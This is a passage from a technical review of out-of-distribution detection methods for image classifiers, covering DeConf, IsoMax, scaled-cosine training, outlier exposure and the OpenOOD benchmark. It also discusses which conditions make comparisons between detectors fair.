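No training label marks an input as an outlier, so g need not behave like the probability in the formula. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, scoring inputs with g gave an AUROC of 44.6% on resized LSUN, which is worse than guessing, while scoring them with h gave 92.0%. DeConf can therefore be useful even if the probabilistic interpretation is wrong.

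The paper tries three versions of h: an inner product, a negative squared distance and a cosine. Its main results use the cosine version, with a perturbation size chosen from in-distribution images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this combination rejected 93.8% of resized LSUN images and 77.0% of SVHN images. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, tuned on outliers from each test source, rejected 91.4% and 82.5%. With a ResNet-34, DeConf did much worse than the tuned Mahalanobis detector on SVHN, rejecting 55.1% of images against 91.9%. The paper calls the Mahalanobis detector "slightly better", which does not convey the size of this gap.

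DeConf also loses some accuracy when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.9% and the ResNet-34's from 78.5% to 75.8%. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, reduced the ResNet's decline to one point. But it also lowered the AUROC of the cosine version, from 92.0% to 87.0% on resized LSUN without perturbation.

On the larger DomainNet images, DeConf was better at detecting a change of style than a new class. Its AUROC was 84.5% on sketches of the known classes, compared with 75.5% for the maximum-softmax baseline. On photographs of new classes, it fell to 69.8%, below the baseline's 75.1%.

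### Cosine similarity with a learned scale

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, arrived independently at almost the same design as DeConf's cosine version. If θⱼ is the angle between the features and the vector of class j, the logit is

s(x) · cos θⱼ, where s(x) = exp(BN(w · f(x) + b))

BN is batch normalization, a standard rescaling step, and w and b are learned during training. The detection score is the largest cosine, without s. It ranks inputs the same way as the nearest distance in IsoMax+ if the features and class vectors are the same, because the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2 cos θ. The two methods differ in how they train the network.

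A cosine has to be multiplied by a scale because it can't exceed 1. With 100 classes, even a cosine of 1 for the correct class and −1 for all the others would give the correct class a probability of only 7%, so the training loss could never become small. A fixed scale solves this but has to be tuned. With a Wide ResNet and resized Tiny ImageNet as outliers, the best fixed scale for CIFAR-10 was 32, which gave an AUROC of 96.5%, compared with 87.1% for a scale of 64. For CIFAR-100, the best was 64, which gave 95.7%. The complete method, with a predicted scale, reached 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 95.8% on CIFAR-100.

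Techapanurak and colleagues tested their method with a version of OD-test that measures AUROC instead of accuracy. The table gives AUROC for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. For ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, the first figure comes from tuning on the test source, and the second is the average result of tuning on other sources. The adversarial tuning column comes from the supplement to the 2020 conference version, *Supplementary Material to "Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity"*.

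| Test outliers | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial examples | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 77.4% | 91.6% → 80.2% | 96.5% → 68.9% | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.1% | 88.1% → 86.1% | 96.8% → 75.3% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 78.5% | 87.9% → 84.9% | 85.4% → 63.9% | 84.2% | 95.5% |
| Food-101 | 84.4% | 90.8% → 83.9% | 67.1% → 62.7% | 72.5% | 90.8% |

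(The appendix to the 2019 paper says that each row names the tuning set. But the figures for the two detectors with nothing to tune match their ordinary results on the named set, so the rows must be test sets.)

The cosine method gives the same result whatever outliers the developer has, while the Mahalanobis detector lost 28 points on SVHN when the tuning outliers came from another dataset. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, because tuning the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial examples, which also needs no outliers, recovered most of the loss. On STL-10, a set of object photographs, the Mahalanobis detector tuned this way scored 93.2%, against 90.3% for the cosine method.

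Techapanurak and colleagues also found that the cropped Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images distributed by Liang and colleagues each have a black frame two pixels wide, which makes them easier to recognise as outliers. The LSUN row above uses versions without the frame. With the frame, ODIN's AUROC when tuned on the test source would have been 94.7% instead of 87.9%. ODIN's original results on cropped images, including its best-known one, are therefore probably too good.

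As with DeConf, accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, from 77.0% to 75.7% for the DenseNet and from 81.0% to 78.5% for the Wide ResNet. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest using the cosine network only for detection and a standard one for classification, but that requires training and running two networks. They leave open why the method works so well.

In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-Based SoftMax Loss*, Noh and colleagues (2023) keep the cosine training but replace the score with a combination of the feature vector's length and the Mahalanobis distance. They report that their method has no detection parameters and runs about three times faster than methods that perturb the input.

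### What developers still choose by hand

None of these methods asks the user to tune a parameter on outliers, but their inventors made many choices that affect detection:

- IsoMax uses plain rather than squared distances and starts every prototype at zero, because the usual random starting values made the results fluctuate. Even computing the probability and its logarithm in two separate steps, instead of the usual combined one, improved the results.
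- IsoMax+ starts the prototypes at random values and switches to a different score.
- DeConf has three versions of h, two possible scores, optional dropout and a perturbation size.
- The cosine method exempts the last layer from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the test on resized Tiny ImageNet, this raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 91.3% to 95.8%. With an extra layer before the output, the same exemption lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 89.9%.

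Researchers could see results on the usual outlier datasets while making these choices. *Generalized ODIN* states that it features the cosine version because it was the most robust in the paper's own analysis, which used the test outliers. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, the inner-product version did better on nearly all the photographs. This selection is much milder than fitting parameters to each outlier dataset, since one design has to serve for all of them. Still, a developer with new data can't assume the published choice is best.

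Retraining is also impossible for someone who has only a finished network. Macêdo and Ludermir answer that most users must train or fine-tune a network on their own data anyway and can still add a post-hoc method afterwards.

### Training on real or generated outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, changes the training data instead of the last layer. Along with the labelled images, the network sees a large collection of unrelated ones and learns to give them equal probabilities for all N classes. The loss is

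−log P_y(x) − λ · (1/N) Σⱼ log Pⱼ(x′)

where x is a training image with label y, x′ is an outlier and λ sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, an even spread over the outlier makes the sum in that term, including its minus sign, equal to 2.30. A prediction with 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others makes it 4.15, so training pushes the network away from confident answers on outliers.

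Outlier exposure doesn't need outliers from the test source, but the developer has to find a suitable collection of other outliers. Because it trains on them, the method doesn't meet the outlier-free condition. Macêdo and Ludermir compared it with IsoMax+ using DenseNets and averaged the results over three outlier datasets. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure and IsoMax+ rejected about the same share of outliers (94.4% and 94.6%), but on CIFAR-100, outlier exposure rejected 36.4% and IsoMax+ rejected 80.6%.

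Developers can generate outliers instead of searching for a collection of them. *Generalized ODIN* mentions an early method that trains a generative model to produce images near the edge of the training distribution. A later method, VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), samples feature vectors, rather than images, from the unlikely regions around each class. The developer then has to choose how far out to sample, much as they would choose the strength of noise images.

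### Results in a common benchmark

Zhang and colleagues included DeConf, VOS and outlier exposure in their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. For outlier exposure, they took the training outliers from ImageNet classes that do not occur in the test outliers. The table shows AUROC for near and far outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10: near / far | ImageNet-200: near / far | ImageNet-1K: near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
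| Standard training, maximum softmax | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Standard training, energy score | 87.6% / 91.2% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| DeConf | 89.1% / 95.5% | 77.3% / 92.3% | 70.8% / 85.5% |
| VOS | 87.7% / 90.8% | 82.5% / 91.0% | – |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 84.8% / 89.0% | – |

DeConf still clearly beat the baseline on far outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, scoring 85.7% against 77.8% on the latter. On near outliers, it scored 5 to 6 points below the baseline on both ImageNet tasks, the same weakness it showed on DomainNet. Its accuracy also fell on every task, most on CIFAR-100, where it dropped from 77.3% to 74.5%.

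Zhang and colleagues find more generally that new training methods do well on CIFAR but not on ImageNet, possibly because the methods need larger models or longer training. For ImageNet-1K, the researchers briefly fine-tuned existing networks when no official version was available, which may have worsened some methods' results. Brief fine-tuning can't explain DeConf's near-outlier result on ImageNet-200, where they trained every network from scratch.

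LogitNorm, a 2022 method that holds the overall size of the logits constant during training, follows the same pattern. It scored 92.3% and 96.7% on CIFAR-10, better than any post-hoc detector in the benchmark, but 74.6% on ImageNet-1K's near outliers, which is below the baseline.

VOS was within 0.2 points of the plain energy score on near outliers, so the generated outliers made almost no difference there. Outlier exposure helped most when the test outliers resembled those used in training. On CIFAR-100, it reached 88.3% on near outliers, which include Tiny ImageNet photographs, but only 81.4% on far ones. DeConf did better on the far outliers without training on any outliers. On ImageNet-200's far outliers, outlier exposure did worse than the baseline. Macêdo and Ludermir's comparison used a different collection of training outliers, which may be why outlier exposure looked so much weaker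 there.

This benchmark doesn't include IsoMax, IsoMax+ or the cosine method, and the large comparisons of 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier concentrate on post-hoc detectors. The evidence for these three methods comes mainly from their inventors' tests on small images, which included few outliers as close to the training data as CIFAR-10 is to CIFAR-100. DeConf's cosine version is very similar to the cosine method, so its losses on ImageNet are a reason to expect the cosine method to lose there too, though a direct test could show otherwise.

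## Which comparisons between detectors are fair

If a table lists IsoMax beside a Mahalanobis detector tuned on the test source, it compares a method that used no outliers with one that used a thousand. Some researchers argue that detectors should be compared only when they have equal access to data, and that none should use real outliers. Others tune every detector on the same outliers.

### The argument for equal, outlier-free conditions

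The argument has four premises:

1. A detector's best settings depend on the outliers it has to detect.
2. Developers rarely know which outliers a deployed classifier will receive.
3. Tuning on outliers that resemble the test outliers therefore makes a detector look better than it would be in use, and it flatters some detectors more than others.
4. A comparison should tell developers which detector is likely to work best in use.

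Every detector in a comparison should have the same data for training and tuning, and these data should include no real outliers.

Lee and colleagues write that tuning on outliers is often impossible because developers don't know them in advance, although half of their own results come from such tuning. *Generalized ODIN* adds that the range of possible outliers is usually too large for any sample to cover, so the choice of sample can bias the detector. The longer version of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that even a developer who has outliers will fit the detector to that particular kind. Tests with several outlier sources support this last claim. When the source changed, detectors with tuned weights on individual features lost a great deal of performance, while those with a single tuned constant lost almost none.

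Tuning detectors under equal conditions and tuning them without outliers are separate requirements. If every detector is tuned on the outlier source used for testing, the conditions are equal, but detectors with flexible parameters still gain the most. A comparison can also avoid outlier data and still be unequal, for example if one detector is tuned on adversarial examples and another uses fixed default settings.

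### Four conditions and two kinds of table

In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, David Macêdo and colleagues turn the argument into an entry test with four conditions:

- The classifier is as accurate as one with standard training.
- It runs as fast and uses as little energy.
- The method uses no outliers or other extra data.
- It has no parameters to tune.

They call a method that meets all four "seamless", and say that only the maximum-softmax baseline and IsoMax did. In a table comparing just these two kinds of training, IsoMax with the entropy score had a higher AUROC than the standard network in all 18 combinations of network, training data and outliers.

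A separate table, labelled unfair, compares IsoMax with ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and a form of adversarial training. The longer version puts the two comparisons under the headings "Fair Comparison" and "Unfair Comparison". Macêdo and Ludermir do the same for IsoMax+ and add a second "unfair" table for outlier exposure.

The "unfair" table doesn't give the rivals every advantage. Its figures for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector come from Lee and colleagues, who tuned both on adversarial examples. Macêdo and colleagues consider this kind of tuning more realistic, but Lee and colleagues also published results from tuning on real outliers. We can see how much this choice matters by counting the combinations in which each rival had a higher AUROC than IsoMax.

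| Rival's tuning data | ODIN ahead of IsoMax | Mahalanobis ahead of IsoMax |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers from the test source | 4 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Adversarial examples | 0 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

Macêdo and colleagues say that the Mahalanobis detector usually wins by less than 2%. In their table, it leads in 13 combinations, by under 2 points in 7 of them. IsoMax leads in the other five, all with the ResNet, by up to 10.9 points.

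### One example: CIFAR-100 against house numbers

Results for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN house numbers as outliers, show how the conditions affect which detector wins. For each result, the baseline column gives the maximum-softmax AUROC from the same paper.

| Detector | Tuning data | AUROC | Baseline AUROC | TNR@TPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | SVHN outliers | 93.8% | 82.7% | 70.6% |
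| ODIN | Adversarial examples | 88.2% | 82.7% | 39.8% |
| ODIN | In-distribution data | 85.6% | 78.1% | 35.3% |
| Mahalanobis | SVHN outliers | 97.2% | 82.7% | 82.5% |
| Mahalanobis | Adversarial examples | 91.8% | 82.7% | 62.2% |
| Mahalanobis | In-distribution data | 89.9% | 78.1% | 43.3% |
| DeConf | In-distribution data | 95.9% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| IsoMax | None | 88.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% |

If any data are allowed, the Mahalanobis detector wins with 97.2%. Without real outliers, DeConf wins with 95.9%. If retraining is also ruled out, the Mahalanobis detector wins again, this time with 91.8%. Under the four conditions, IsoMax is the only method in the table left to compete with the baseline. (IsoMax+, which came later, also meets them and reached 96.3% in Macêdo and Ludermir's tests.)

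The baseline has no parameters to tune, so its scores help to show which results come from the same network. Lee and colleagues report the same baseline scores on every measure for both kinds of tuning, so they almost certainly used one network. Comparing the two sets of results therefore isolates the effect of the tuning data. Tuning on adversarial examples instead of real outliers lowered AUROC by 5.6 points for ODIN and 5.4 points for the Mahalanobis detector.

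The other differences are harder to interpret. *Generalized ODIN* states that all the methods in its comparison with Lee and colleagues use the same DenseNet. This must mean the same architecture, not necessarily the same trained weights, because the baseline scores 78.1% in one paper and 82.7% in the other. ODIN scores 2.6 points lower with in-distribution tuning than with adversarial tuning, but the baseline is 4.6 points lower in the same comparison, so differences between the trained networks could account for ODIN's whole drop.

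The same problem affects IsoMax's lead of 0.4 points over ODIN. The longer version of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports five-run averages of 88.7% for IsoMax and 88.1% for ODIN, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6. That is close to a tie, although the paper says IsoMax considerably outperforms ODIN in every scenario.

The ranking of the detectors also depends on the measure. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, ODIN rejects more house numbers than IsoMax with all three kinds of tuning data. Readers can't see this from the comparison with ODIN because the "unfair" table omits this measure (TNR@TPR95), which the "fair" table includes.

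### Developers who have outliers

The second premise doesn't hold for every developer. A factory may have photographs of wrong parts that once reached its conveyor belt, and a hospital may have scans from a machine it no longer uses. A ranking of detectors tuned without outliers could lead these developers to overlook a detector that would work well when tuned with such images.

A comparison can give detectors equal conditions even if it lets them use outliers for tuning. People who have some outliers to tune with still don't know every kind that will arrive, so the most useful comparison for them would tune every detector on the same outliers and then test on outliers from a different source.

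The longer version of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes a similar comparison. It adds ODIN's temperature and perturbation to both a standard network and an IsoMax network, and tunes both on outliers. According to the paper, the tuning has to be repeated for each pairing of training data and outliers, so it probably uses outliers from the test source. The table shows TNR@TPR95 averaged over the outlier datasets, and all results use the entropy score.

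| Network and training data | Standard | IsoMax | Standard with tuned ODIN | IsoMax with tuned ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 53.3% | 84.1% | 91.9% | 95.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 45.1% | 64.4% | 83.1% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 90.1% | 95.9% | 95.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.8% | 78.6% | 73.7% | 85.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 22.4% | 41.8% | 64.0% | 77.9% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 71.7% | 92.4% | 79.9% | 93.5% |

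IsoMax beats standard training in all six rows, both when neither network uses ODIN and when both do. In the unequal comparison, where only the standard network has tuned ODIN, each wins three rows. A developer who has a standard CIFAR-100 classifier and suitable outliers would gain more from tuning ODIN than from retraining with IsoMax.

The same detector doesn't always win under equal conditions, though. The paper also tests label smoothing, which trains a classifier to aim for slightly less than full confidence. When label smoothing was tuned on outliers for both networks, the standard DenseNet rejected 70.7% of outliers on CIFAR-10, and the IsoMax network rejected only 60.3%.

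### Speed and accuracy as entry conditions

Two of the four conditions concern a detector's practical drawbacks rather than the data it uses. Macêdo and Ludermir list which conditions each method fails.

| Method | Tuning | Extra training data | Slower | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoMax, IsoMax+ | No | No | No | No |
| Gram | No | No | Yes | No |
| Scaled cosine | No | No | No | Yes |
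| DeConf | Yes, on in-distribution data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outlier exposure | No | Yes | No | No |
| ODIN, Mahalanobis | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The Gram detector and the cosine method use no outliers and need no tuning, but the rules exclude the Gram detector because it requires too much computation and the cosine method because it reduces accuracy. As a result, the softmax baseline is the only method from another research group in the "fair" tables.

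The list of eligible methods is also too short. The paper's table marks energy-based detection as needing both tuning and extra data, which is true of the version that fine-tunes the network on outliers. The plain energy score with its temperature fixed at 1 needs neither and appears to meet all four conditions. The largest logit and ODIN with T = 1000 and no perturbation also appear to meet them.

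How much accuracy a developer should give up for better outlier detection depends on how rare outliers are. Macêdo and Ludermir allow a loss of one point, and they have good reasons to care about accuracy, since classification is usually the main purpose of the system and outliers may be rare. On CIFAR-100, DeConf reduced a DenseNet's accuracy by 1.1 points, just over that limit, while IsoMax did not reduce it. But DeConf rejected 77.0% of house-number images, and IsoMax rejected 23.4%.

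If 1% of 10,000 inputs are house numbers, DeConf misclassifies about 109 more of the 9,900 in-distribution images than IsoMax does, but catches about 54 more of the 100 outliers. If 5% are house numbers, DeConf misclassifies about 105 more in-distribution images and catches 268 more outliers. If a wrong label and a missed outlier are equally harmful, DeConf becomes the better choice once outliers exceed about 2% of inputs. This calculation ignores differences between the two papers' networks, and that a detector also flags some misclassified images. Still, it shows why a table should report accuracy and let readers weigh it, instead of excluding a method for losing slightly too much accuracy.

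### Retraining is also an unequal condition

IsoMax and DeConf require control over training, while ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector work on an already trained network. Comparing a detector from the first pair with one from the second can therefore be unfair even if neither uses outlier data.

The longer version of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* replies that most developers have to train a network anyway, and that training with IsoMax takes no longer than standard training. ODIN's perturbation, by contrast, makes every image slower to score.

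This reply is strong for detectors that perturb the input, but it doesn't apply to all post-hoc methods. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on ImageNet photographs and found that the maximum softmax, the largest logit and ReAct add little or no time to classification. A developer with a large trained network may well prefer one of these to retraining.

The way a network is trained can also change a post-hoc detector's results. Zhang and colleagues tested ASH on two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K, one with standard training and the other with AugMix, which blends altered copies of the training images. ASH's AUROC on near outliers was 78.2% with the first network and 82.2% with the second. The maximum-softmax baseline gained only 1.5 points. If a paper tests its own detector on the AugMix network but copies another detector's result from the standard one, the improvement it reports could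 come entirely from the training.

### Defaults and pretraining

A method with no tuning step can still use settings that were chosen with outliers, such as ODIN's usual temperature. Choosing IsoMax's constant of 10 requires only in-distribution data, but Macêdo and colleagues support their claim that it needs no tuning with detection results, which require outliers.

Macêdo and Ludermir reply that using the same constant everywhere is different from tuning it for each dataset. For ODIN, Lee and colleagues chose among 44 settings of temperature and perturbation size separately for each of 18 combinations of network, training data and outliers. These choices could carry up to 98 bits of information about the outliers. Choosing one constant from ten candidates for all 18 combinations could carry only 3.3 bits, though other design decisions would add to the 3.3.

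A stricter check is to test methods on outliers collected after the methods were designed. The mislabelled ImageNet photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues published in 2026 provided such a test for many older detectors, and those that reshape activations did badly.

Comparing a pretrained model with a network trained only on ImageNet is also unequal, even if the developer tunes nothing on outliers. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images. For DINOv2, they trained only a final classification layer on ImageNet-1K. It detected outliers better than an ImageNet-trained classifier of the same size in every case, and it classified more accurately. But both CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, probably including many of the kinds of object used as outliers in the test.

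### Reusing validation images

Macêdo and colleagues also object that *Generalized ODIN* measures detection on the same in-distribution images it used to choose the perturbation size. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds that these images should have been held out from the training set, which would probably have reduced accuracy further.

The objection is correct in principle, but the effect is probably small. The choice is among only six values and doesn't use AUROC, and with ten thousand images, any large subset would lead to much the same choice. Even adding the perturbation at all raised DeConf's average AUROC by only 2 points on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. Unless the DenseNet behaved very differently, reuse can't explain DeConf's 7-point lead over IsoMax on house numbers.

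Separating the images doesn't require a smaller training set either, because they can come from the official test set, as in OpenOOD.

The longer version of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes the same criticism of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' description of a separate validation set of 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers for each pair of datasets.

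### A shared validation set

The OpenOOD benchmark follows a different rule. It lets detectors tune on real outliers but gives all of them the same ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure for version 1.5:

1. Set aside some in-distribution test images for validation, 1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K.
2. Set aside validation outliers whose classes do not appear among the test outliers.
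3. Try a range of settings for each post-hoc detector, and keep the one with the highest AUROC on the validation data.
4. Measure that setting on all the test datasets, and average the results for near and far outliers separately.

For methods that retrain the classifier, the benchmark uses validation data to select the best saved version of the network and keeps the methods' official values for other settings whenever possible. For post-hoc detectors, it searches for the settings, so the two groups aren't treated fully equally.

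The rule is stricter than most earlier practice. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues say this overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. That version's results also came from a single training run, while version 1.5 averages three runs, except on ImageNet-1K.

#### Where the validation outliers come from

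Different classes can still come from the same collection of images, and in OpenOOD they do.

| Training data | Validation outliers | Near test outliers | Far test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
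| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Tiny ImageNet makes up half of the near average on CIFAR, and OpenImage-O makes up a third of the far average on ImageNet. If tuning on either source raised a detector's AUROC by 3 points on that source alone, the near average on CIFAR would rise by 1.5 points or the far average on ImageNet by 1 point. Many gaps between detectors in the benchmark are no larger than this. Researchers could remove the advantage by also reporting an average that leaves out the source used for tuning.

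The validation set also favours detectors that suit its kind of outlier. On CIFAR, the benchmark tunes detectors on photographs of objects, then tests them on digits and textures as well. A detector whose best setting varies with the type of outlier has to use one setting for all of them. A developer with only one collection of outliers would face the same constraint, but a different validation set might change the ranking.

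#### Costs in columns of their own

Zhang and colleagues divide methods into groups, including post-hoc methods, training without outliers and training with outliers, and mark the best result in each group. They report classification accuracy in its own column and time the detectors separately. They do not exclude methods for being slow or inaccurate.

Reporting classification accuracy alongside detection scores lets readers see trade-offs that an entry condition would hide. CSI, a contrastive training method, raised the AUROC for near outliers on CIFAR-10 from the baseline's 88.0% to 89.5%, but its classification accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 95.1% for standard training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 77.3%. A table of detection scores alone would make CSI look like a modest improvement on CIFAR-10.

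The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the in-distribution data. On ImageNet-1K, this reduced most methods' AUROC on near outliers by more than 10 points. Two papers can therefore use the same outliers and still report different results if they count different images as in-distribution.

#### How papers in 2026 use the rule

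Many papers now follow OpenOOD's approach, but their labels don't always make this clear. Kim, Yoon and Jin's "training-free" detectors and the "fixed α" rows in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* both depend on OpenOOD's validation outliers. A reader who needs an outlier-free method could easily overlook this.

Strictly banning outlier data from tuning can also make a comparison less fair. *One Model, Many Behaviors* retuned its detectors, and using published defaults instead would have favoured the standard training recipe.

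Mondal and colleagues report results for tuning with OpenOOD's real outliers and for tuning with held-out classes. This is more useful than choosing one rule for everyone, because developers with and without outliers can each read the results that apply to them.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge whether a comparison is fair if the paper gives the following information for every detector:

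- which data the researchers used to train the network and tune the detector, including pretraining data and any surrogates
- whether any tuning outliers share a source with the test outliers, with a second average that leaves out the shared source
- which settings they tried, how they chose between them and which they kept
- a result without real outliers, from a fixed default or surrogates, next to any result that used them
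- the maximum-softmax result on the same network, and whether the other figures are new or copied from another paper
- both AUROC and FPR95, with the convention for FPR95 and the variation between training runs
- classification accuracy and the time per image
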